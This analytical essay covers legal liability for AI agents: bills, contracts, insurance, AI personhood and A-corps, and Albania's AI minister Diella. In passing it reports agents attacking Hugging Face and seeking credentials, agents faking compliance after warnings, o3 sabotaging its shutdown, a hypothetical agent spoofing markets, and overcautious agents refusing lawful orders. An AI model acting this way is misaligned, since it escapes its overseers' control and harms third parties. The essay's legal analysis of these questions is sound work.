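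| New Jersey Assembly Bill A5607 | Companies that provide chatbots | An injury to a user from the chatbot, even if the company took all reasonable care | In committee in October 2026 |

None of these would help a victim today. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported that Congress had not passed any federal AI law and would not meet again until after the November elections. The Hawley-Murphy bill was still a proposal on 9 November. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

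### What a contract can shift

Dickinson Wright points out that contracts are moving in the opposite direction from the bills. The updated commercial terms of one of the biggest developers of AI agents make the business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. An administrator who accepts such terms may give up their company's right to recover its losses from the developer.

A contract between two companies cannot take away the right of people harmed by the agent to sue either company, because those people did not agree to it. Similarly, Y's terms with Alice did not bind the people whose documents leaked. A company also cannot use a contract to transfer its criminal sentence to a customer.

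A contract between the companies, though, can determine which of them finally bears the cost. Suppose an agent causes strangers $500,000 in financial losses, and a court puts 60% of the fault on the developer and 40% on the deployer. Without an agreement, the developer would bear $300,000 and the deployer $200,000. If the deployer has promised to reimburse the developer for all such claims, the deployer bears the full $500,000. The words "solely responsible" may not by themselves create a duty to reimburse, because a deployer can give up its own claims against the developer without promising to pay what the developer owes others.

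The promise is worth only what the deployer can pay. If the deployer has $150,000, the developer can still lose $350,000 to the victims. A large deployer covers the whole cost, which removes much of the developer's reason to fix the agent. The council with the flawed complaints score needs a contract that makes its vendor pay for bad results, but these terms would make the council pay.

Contracts can also affect victims indirectly. If a deployer agreed to test the agent and approve every important action, the developer can show the agreement to a jury as evidence that the deployer was at fault. California's statute allows such evidence. An administrator should therefore not agree to supervise an agent if her staff don't have time to do it.

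The model bill described in the Future of Life Institute's *Product Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) would prevent developers of the most advanced AI models from shifting their liability to other businesses by contract. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act is less strict. It would make contract terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

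The less strict rule seems better where the customer has real control. A bank that gives an agent access to its payment system knows more than the developer about what could go wrong there, and may reasonably accept that risk for a lower price. A small shop that clicks to accept standard terms lacks both that knowledge and the bargaining power. Public agencies have a further reason for caution, because American law often restricts their power to promise unlimited reimbursement.

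### Agents from several companies

Even a single agent may involve a model developer, a vendor, a deployer and an employee who started it without telling anyone. More parties can become involved when agents give each other work. Suppose a landlord's agent, checking an applicant's income, asks a screening company's agent, which asks a data broker's agent. The broker's agent breaks into a payroll company's systems and copies the records of 2,000 workers, and no person has seen any of the requests between the agents.

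The payroll company would have its best claim against the broker, which ran the agent that broke in. In California, the broker, the landlord and the screening company could not defend themselves by arguing that their agents acted autonomously. The landlord and the screening company could still argue that they asked only for one person's income and could not have foreseen a break-in. The screening company's position would be weaker if it had chosen the broker without checking how the broker's agent gets data.

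Courts sometimes excuse an earlier participant from liability because someone else's deliberate crime intervened. That argument is weak here if courts treat the broker's agent as a tool, since a tool can't commit a crime and nobody at the broker intended one. Foreseeability would be a better argument for the landlord.

Proposals to hold the whole supply chain responsible only partly cover this case. The Future of Life Institute would let victims recover the full loss from any liable developer, distributor or deployer of a model, and then divide the cost by each company's contribution. But the three agents may run on three different models, and their companies may have no contract with each other and no link except the messages their agents exchanged.

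The AI LEAD Act would let a deployer ask the court to dismiss it from a case if the developer is available and solvent (National Law Review, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025). That is fair to a small landlord who used a finished product without changing it. The dismissal helps the payroll company only if the remaining defendant's product caused the harm.

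The agents might also form contracts. Nearly every state has adopted a uniform law under which electronic agents can form binding contracts that no human has reviewed. If the screening company's agent accepts the broker's terms to place its request, the company may have agreed to bear the broker's losses. A deployer can reduce this risk by forbidding its agent to accept new terms and keeping a record of every request the agent sends to another company's agent.

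### Compulsory insurance

A right to compensation is worth little if the responsible company cannot pay. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the developer can lose at most $1 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year. A precaution that costs $3 million a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected damage by $5 million a year, but the developer's expected loss by only $500,000. A developer that considers only its own money will therefore not take the precaution.

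Compulsory insurance for the full $10 billion could change this. If the insurer bases the premium on the risk, the precaution lowers the premium by about $5 million and is worth its cost. The insurer then has a reason to inspect the developer, which scattered future victims cannot do.

Keith reports that the congressional panel discussed a scheme based on the Price-Anderson Act, which has covered American nuclear power since 1957. Under the Act, each reactor's operator buys a fixed amount of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute to a common fund, up to a limit, and the law caps their total liability. This gives every operator a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants.

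In the example, if the law capped liability and insurance at $2 billion, the precaution would save only $1 million in premiums, and the developer would again have no financial reason to take it. Insurers have decades of records on cars and reactors but very few on AI agents, so their first premiums would be guesses. If they charged careful and careless companies the same premium, the insurance would compensate victims without encouraging companies to take care.

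A common fund would suit the few companies that train the most advanced models, because regulators know who they are. It would suit the many deployers less well, who would probably need ordinary insurance policies tied to what their agents have permission to do. Liability policies commonly exclude criminal acts, so if Congress made it a crime to run an agent recklessly, a compulsory scheme would have to require insurers to pay the victims anyway and then recover the money from the company.

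## Proposals to hold AI agents themselves responsible

Liability and insurance have to apply to a person or company, and sometimes there may be none. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, the agent keeps running for years, and then it harms somebody.

Suppose the owner was a retired engineer who gave the agent $50,000 to trade with and told nobody. Eight months after his death, the agent finds that it can move prices by placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone accepts. This is spoofing, which American law forbids on futures markets. The agent makes $30,000, and other traders lose $400,000. They might have a claim against the engineer's estate, or against the developer if it was careless. But the heirs have never heard of the agent, and penalties can no longer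 deter the engineer.

Some scholars would only change how courts treat an AI agent's conduct. Others would give the agent legal duties, or let it hold property and appear in court as a defendant.

### Intent without a mind

The least demanding proposal would not change the agent's legal status. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts do not need to know whether a machine has a mind, because they have never been able to look into human minds either. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man said he was joking when he signed an agreement to sell his farm. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had seemed serious. Courts also convict corporations of crimes that require intent.

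Gervais and Nay would let a court treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for the purposes of a particular legal rule, and then attribute that conduct to the people and companies behind the agent. They write, "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target." They propose five factors for deciding when a court should do this. Spoofing is a good test of the proposal because American law defines it as placing an order with the intention of cancelling it before it is filled.

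| Factor | The dead engineer's agent |
|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative: how far the agent went beyond what a person directed | The engineer asked for profits, and the agent chose the method |
| Goal persistence: whether it kept adapting to obstacles | Strong, if it changed its orders whenever they stopped moving the price |
| Inducement of reliance: whether the design encourages people to trust it | Weak, because the engineer did not build it to win anyone's trust |
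| Opacity: whether anyone can explain or reconstruct what it did | Depends on the records that survive |
| Deployment context: whether the setting is high-risk or the users are vulnerable | Finance, which Gervais and Nay count as high-risk |

They tested persistence themselves in fifty trials. The agents met repeated failures, but none drifted from its goal, even when it gave up on the task. Under extreme constraints, some agents switched programming languages or wrote encryption code by hand, which nothing in their instructions had suggested. This shows that agents can find their own means to a goal, but a court would still have to decide how much weight to give that. Mondaq points out that the five factors are not yet a recognised legal test. Gervais and Nay also expect the answer to vary, so the same conduct might count as intentional in a claim for compensation but not in a prosecution.

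The approach does not try to restore assumptions 1 or 6, because the agent faces no penalty and answers to nobody. It depends on assumption 2, that somebody can identify the principals. For the traders, it would remove the argument that nobody intended to cancel the orders, but it would not give them a defendant who can pay. Gervais and Nay address that problem separately, with compulsory insurance or a common compensation fund. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls no-fault compensation the "net", because it pays victims quickly without deciding who was to blame.

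### Dogs, wolves and collars

Harvard scholars Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph base their model on the law on dogs and wolves. As Weinstock explains in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), they classify AI agents by how dangerous they are and how firmly a responsible person controls them. A Pomeranian, such as Air Canada's chatbot, does little harm and has an obvious owner. A pit bull, such as a military system, is dangerous but owned. A fox is a nuisance without an owner, and Weinstock's example is an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code. A wolf is both dangerous and ownerless, such as an agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet.

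Gervais and Nay observe that the law has long made owners and keepers pay for harm their animals cause, regardless of what the animals intended. They add that nobody designs a dog's aims, whereas developers design AI systems. Victims of an AI agent may therefore have a claim against its maker as well as its keeper.

The categories are useful only if people apply them carefully. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pit bulls that had escaped their owner's control, because OpenAI had trained them and was running them. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* instead presents the attack as one version of the wolf scenario. Calling the agents wolves would suggest that they had no owner, and a careless owner would benefit if a court believed that.

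Zittrain describes some agents as "set it and forget it" because they keep running after their original task no longer serves a purpose. The engineer's agent is one example, and Weinstock compares such agents to stray dogs. The group proposes a digital collar, a standard label showing the agent's owner and permissions. A bank's website could refuse agents without a collar, and a shop could let them browse but not buy.

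A collar is meant to restore assumption 2. In the example, it would name the dead engineer, so the traders would at least know whose estate to approach. A collar that expired would do more. If the engineer had needed to renew it every three months, his broker would have shut the agent out within three months of his death, well before the spoofing began. The proposal is weakest where a market does not check collars, since an agent without one would trade there.

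### Agents that refuse illegal orders

Identifying an AI agent's owner does not improve the agent's conduct. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that the law should impose duties on AI agents directly and require developers to design agents that fulfil them. An agent would be loyal to its principal only within the law and would refuse illegal orders. The proposal concerns future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. It would start with high-stakes uses, such as government, and with core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

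O'Keefe and colleagues think language models can already read statutes and reason about them with some reliability, so programmers no longer have to translate each law into code, as earlier scholars imagined they would. A future agent could look up the current law and consult a lawyer in a hard case.

O'Keefe and colleagues worry mainly about the use of AI agents in government. An official who receives an unlawful order may refuse it, but an agent trained only to obey, which they call an "AI henchman", would carry it out. Liability afterwards is a weak safeguard in government because legal immunities often protect the state and its officials. They therefore present their proposal as an addition to liability rules.

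The proposal works around assumption 1 by having the developer train the agent to comply instead of threatening it with a penalty. It satisfies assumption 6 only formally, because an agent that breaks its duty still has nothing to lose. The duty would still be useful in court, since a breach would be evidence that the developer had not met its own obligation.

This proposal could have prevented the traders' loss even in a market that did not check collars, because a law-following agent would not spoof, even if nobody was left to sue. The agent might also stop trading altogether after its principal died. Under the Restatement, a principal's death ends a human agent's authority once the agent has notice of it, and a legislature could apply the same rule to software. But someone would still have to notify the agent of the death, and nobody knew the agent existed.

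Training may also fail. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but went ahead anyway. An overly cautious agent, on the other hand, would obstruct lawful work. Suppose officials give an agent 10,000 orders, ten of them illegal. If it refuses nine of the illegal orders and 1% of the lawful ones, about 100 of its roughly 109 refusals will be wrong. A refusal should therefore send the order to someone independent of the official who gave it, rather than block it outright.

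### A company run by AI agents

The next proposal would give AI agents something to lose. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a story set in 2030, in which a man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from several other companies. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

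Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems of identity. Thin identity links an agent's act to a human, much as banks must know who their customers are. Thick identity means sorting AI systems into lasting units, each with its own coherent set of goals, so that a penalty falls on whatever caused the harm. They illustrate the second problem with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishment will not deter Betty.

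They think thin identity will not be enough. An owner may be dead, abroad or penniless, and even a careful owner cannot check every decision without losing the benefit of delegating. They point out that when a Walmart employee kills someone, the law punishes the employee as well as allowing suits against Walmart.

The comparison omits that a developer trains an agent's dispositions (assumption 3) and can change them, whereas Walmart did not create its employee's character. Holding developers liable can therefore improve an agent's conduct more than holding an employer liable can improve an employee's character. Arbel and colleagues correctly reply that developers cannot reliably give an agent the goals they intend. This means that even careful developers could not prevent some harms.

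Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a registered company that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. The public record would have to show its human owners. The idea is less remote than it sounds, since several American states already let an AI system operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight, according to Gervais and Nay.

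The owner would give an AI manager a secret digital key, and the law would treat anything signed with it as an act of the company. The manager could issue other agents limited permissions, such as permission to read network settings or spend up to $100. Each signature would leave a record of who authorised what. The company could not escape liability by saying that an agent exceeded its instructions, because the law would recognise only the company as an actor.

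Arbel and colleagues expect this to solve the problem of thick identity without anyone having to count agents. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, so the manager has reason to share the key only with agents whose goals match its own. Arbel and colleagues predict that, in markets that do not yet exist, companies whose managers share the key carelessly will run out of money and disappear, and each surviving company will behave as if it had one set of goals.

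Of these proposals, only the A-corp tries to restore all three assumptions. The register identifies the owner (assumption 2), a court can take the company's property (assumption 6), and the loss should matter to an agent that needs the property for its goals (assumption 1). When the engineer died, his shares would pass to his heirs. The traders could sue the company directly and take its $80,000, or 20 cents for each dollar they lost. The heirs would lose the company but keep their other property, because Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability.

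### Whether a penalty can deter a machine

Gervais and Nay say that an AI system cannot feel shame and that no punishment can deter it. Arbel and colleagues answer that deterrence does not require feelings, only a system that changes its behaviour when that behaviour carries a greater penalty. The trading agent is a favourable case for their argument because its goal is to make money, and a court can take money away.

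Suppose the agent aims for the highest average balance. If it trades honestly, it keeps what it has. Spoofing would add $30,000, but with a 30% chance that a court finds out and seizes everything in its A-corp.

| Money in the A-corp | Average balance if it trades honestly | Average balance if it spoofs |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $56,000 |
| $70,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $91,000 |

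The agent spoofs when it has $50,000 but not when it has more than $70,000. An A-corp would therefore need a minimum amount of capital, which would rise with the profit from breaking the law and fall with the chance of detection.

The calculation also assumes that the agent's goal depends on its balance after the court case. If its developer trained it to maximise each day's profit, a seizure next year would not affect its choices. Arbel and colleagues say that every goal needs resources, but an agent about to finish its task has little further use for them. The agents in the Hugging Face attack likewise took more risks once they thought they had failed.

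Arbel and colleagues cite as evidence that AI agents respond to incentives the fact that agents already change their methods when a tool is slow or missing. They also built an online simulation in which readers can vary a legal penalty and watch language models adjust. The simulation shows how models react to a penalty in a described situation. While working on a real test, many of OpenAI's agents reacted to a warning by faking compliance. A penalty may teach an agent to hide violations rather than avoid them. Signed records make hiding harder, as long as someone other than the agent keeps them.

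### Copies and retraining

Punishing people relies on each person existing only once. An AI agent could copy itself to another server before a court seized its money, and the copy could carry on. Arbel and colleagues reply that a copy without money or computing power is as harmless as DNA in a test tube. That is true only if the copy cannot steal what it needs, and many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get credentials or computing resources.

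Another objection is that if the developer retrains or replaces the model before the penalty is imposed, the penalty will fall on a system that did nothing wrong. Schmitz and Bryson objected to AI systems in the chain of responsibility for much the same reason. An A-corp partly solves this, because it would keep its name, debts and reputation when its model changed, as a company does when its staff leave. The traders could still collect from it, but the prospect of paying would deter today's model only if its goals covered what happens after it is replaced.

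There is a little evidence on whether models distinguish between themselves and their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the instructions added that the machine held the model's only copy and that the model would never run again, models that already resisted shutdown resisted more often. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models count their copies as a form of survival. The results also changed when the researchers reworded other parts of the instructions, so the models may simply have been sensitive to phrasing.

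### Arresting an agent like a ship

An A-corp works only if somebody has registered it. Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind are more concerned with agents whose owner nobody can find, and they compare these agents to ships. A shipowner may be abroad or hidden behind a series of companies, so maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself. If no owner appears to defend the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo and pay the victim.

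On this view, personhood is a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately, without settling whether a machine is conscious. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, mainly to protect it and to recognise the local Māori people's relationship with it. An ownerless trading agent might instead get only responsibilities, so that a court could penalise it but it could not vote or claim welfare. It would also need an address, such as a register entry or a cryptographic identity, so that a court could identify it.

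This restores assumption 6 and makes assumption 2 less important, because the victim has to find only the agent, not its owner. It works without assumption 1, since a seizure compensates victims and stops the agent even if it deters nothing. In the engineer's case, a court could freeze the brokerage account and order the hosting company to switch the agent off.

But a court could do both without calling the agent a person, because the account belongs to the engineer's estate and the hosting company has to obey court orders. Personhood would make a difference only if nobody could establish who owned the money, which is most likely with an anonymous cryptocurrency wallet. The comparison with ships fails in that case. A court can hold a ship in harbour because the ship cannot leave without its crew, but it cannot empty a wallet if only the agent has the key.

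*Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, observes that when legal theorists argue for it, they tend to cite either a 1972 article on rights for trees and rivers or the legal standing of corporations. Neither is a close match, because a river has human guardians and a corporation has owners and managers, while an agent with no owner has no one in a similar role.

Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* expresses doubt that anyone can design a complete legal framework for AI agents in advance, and favors letting agency law develop case by case. This approach works less well for ownerless agents than for ordinary disputes, where there is a person or company to sue, because victims with nobody to sue rarely bring the cases that would develop the law.

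### A shield for developers

Gervais and Nay fear that personhood would move blame away from people who still have meaningful control. A developer could put each of its agents into a separate A-corp with $10,000. If one agent caused $400,000 in losses, the victims would get $10,000, and the developer would keep any profits it had already taken out. California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy would probably not help, since limited liability is a different defence. According to Arbel and colleagues, the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki wanted to ban algorithms from running businesses because he expected such companies to be useful mainly for crime.

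Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already ignore a company's separate status when its owners have given it too little money or used it to hide fraud. Anyone who negligently creates a harmful AI system would also stay personally liable. They would accept unlimited liability for owners if experience showed it was necessary.

Those safeguards require a lawsuit, and a trader who has lost $5,000 is unlikely to start one over how an A-corp was funded. It would be safer to use the agent's assets in addition to human liability. The traders would take the $80,000 in the A-corp first, and the remaining $320,000 would come from insurance that the owner or developer had to buy in advance. The agent would then have assets to lose, and nobody would gain by using it to avoid liability.

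### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his new government. Diella had started that January as a virtual assistant on the state's online services portal. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption. At the time, the government gave no details about how people would oversee it.

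The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella. It did not make Diella answerable for anything, although the title of minister suggested that a machine had taken public office. Legally, Diella was therefore a tool of the prime minister's office, and Rama would have to answer to parliament for its decisions. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional.

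None of the three assumptions holds for Diella as a minister. It has no salary or career to lose. Its principals are unclear, because a minister is supposed to serve the public, but Diella depends on the prime minister who set it up and the state agency that built it. Parliament cannot question Diella, and a court cannot convict it, as they could a human minister, so a company that loses a tender unfairly needs a named official whose decision it can challenge.

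Rama argued for Diella on the grounds that software cannot take a bribe, but the people who build it and choose its criteria can. In December 2025 a court placed the head of the agency that had developed Diella, and her deputy, under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected manipulation of the agency's own tenders. The allegations concerned the officials' conduct, not Diella's output. But whoever controls such a system can influence every tender it decides, and a system built only to obey would not refuse illegal instructions. A system that refused them, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, would be more useful to Albania than one with a ministerial title, provided that someone outside the government tested whether it did refuse.
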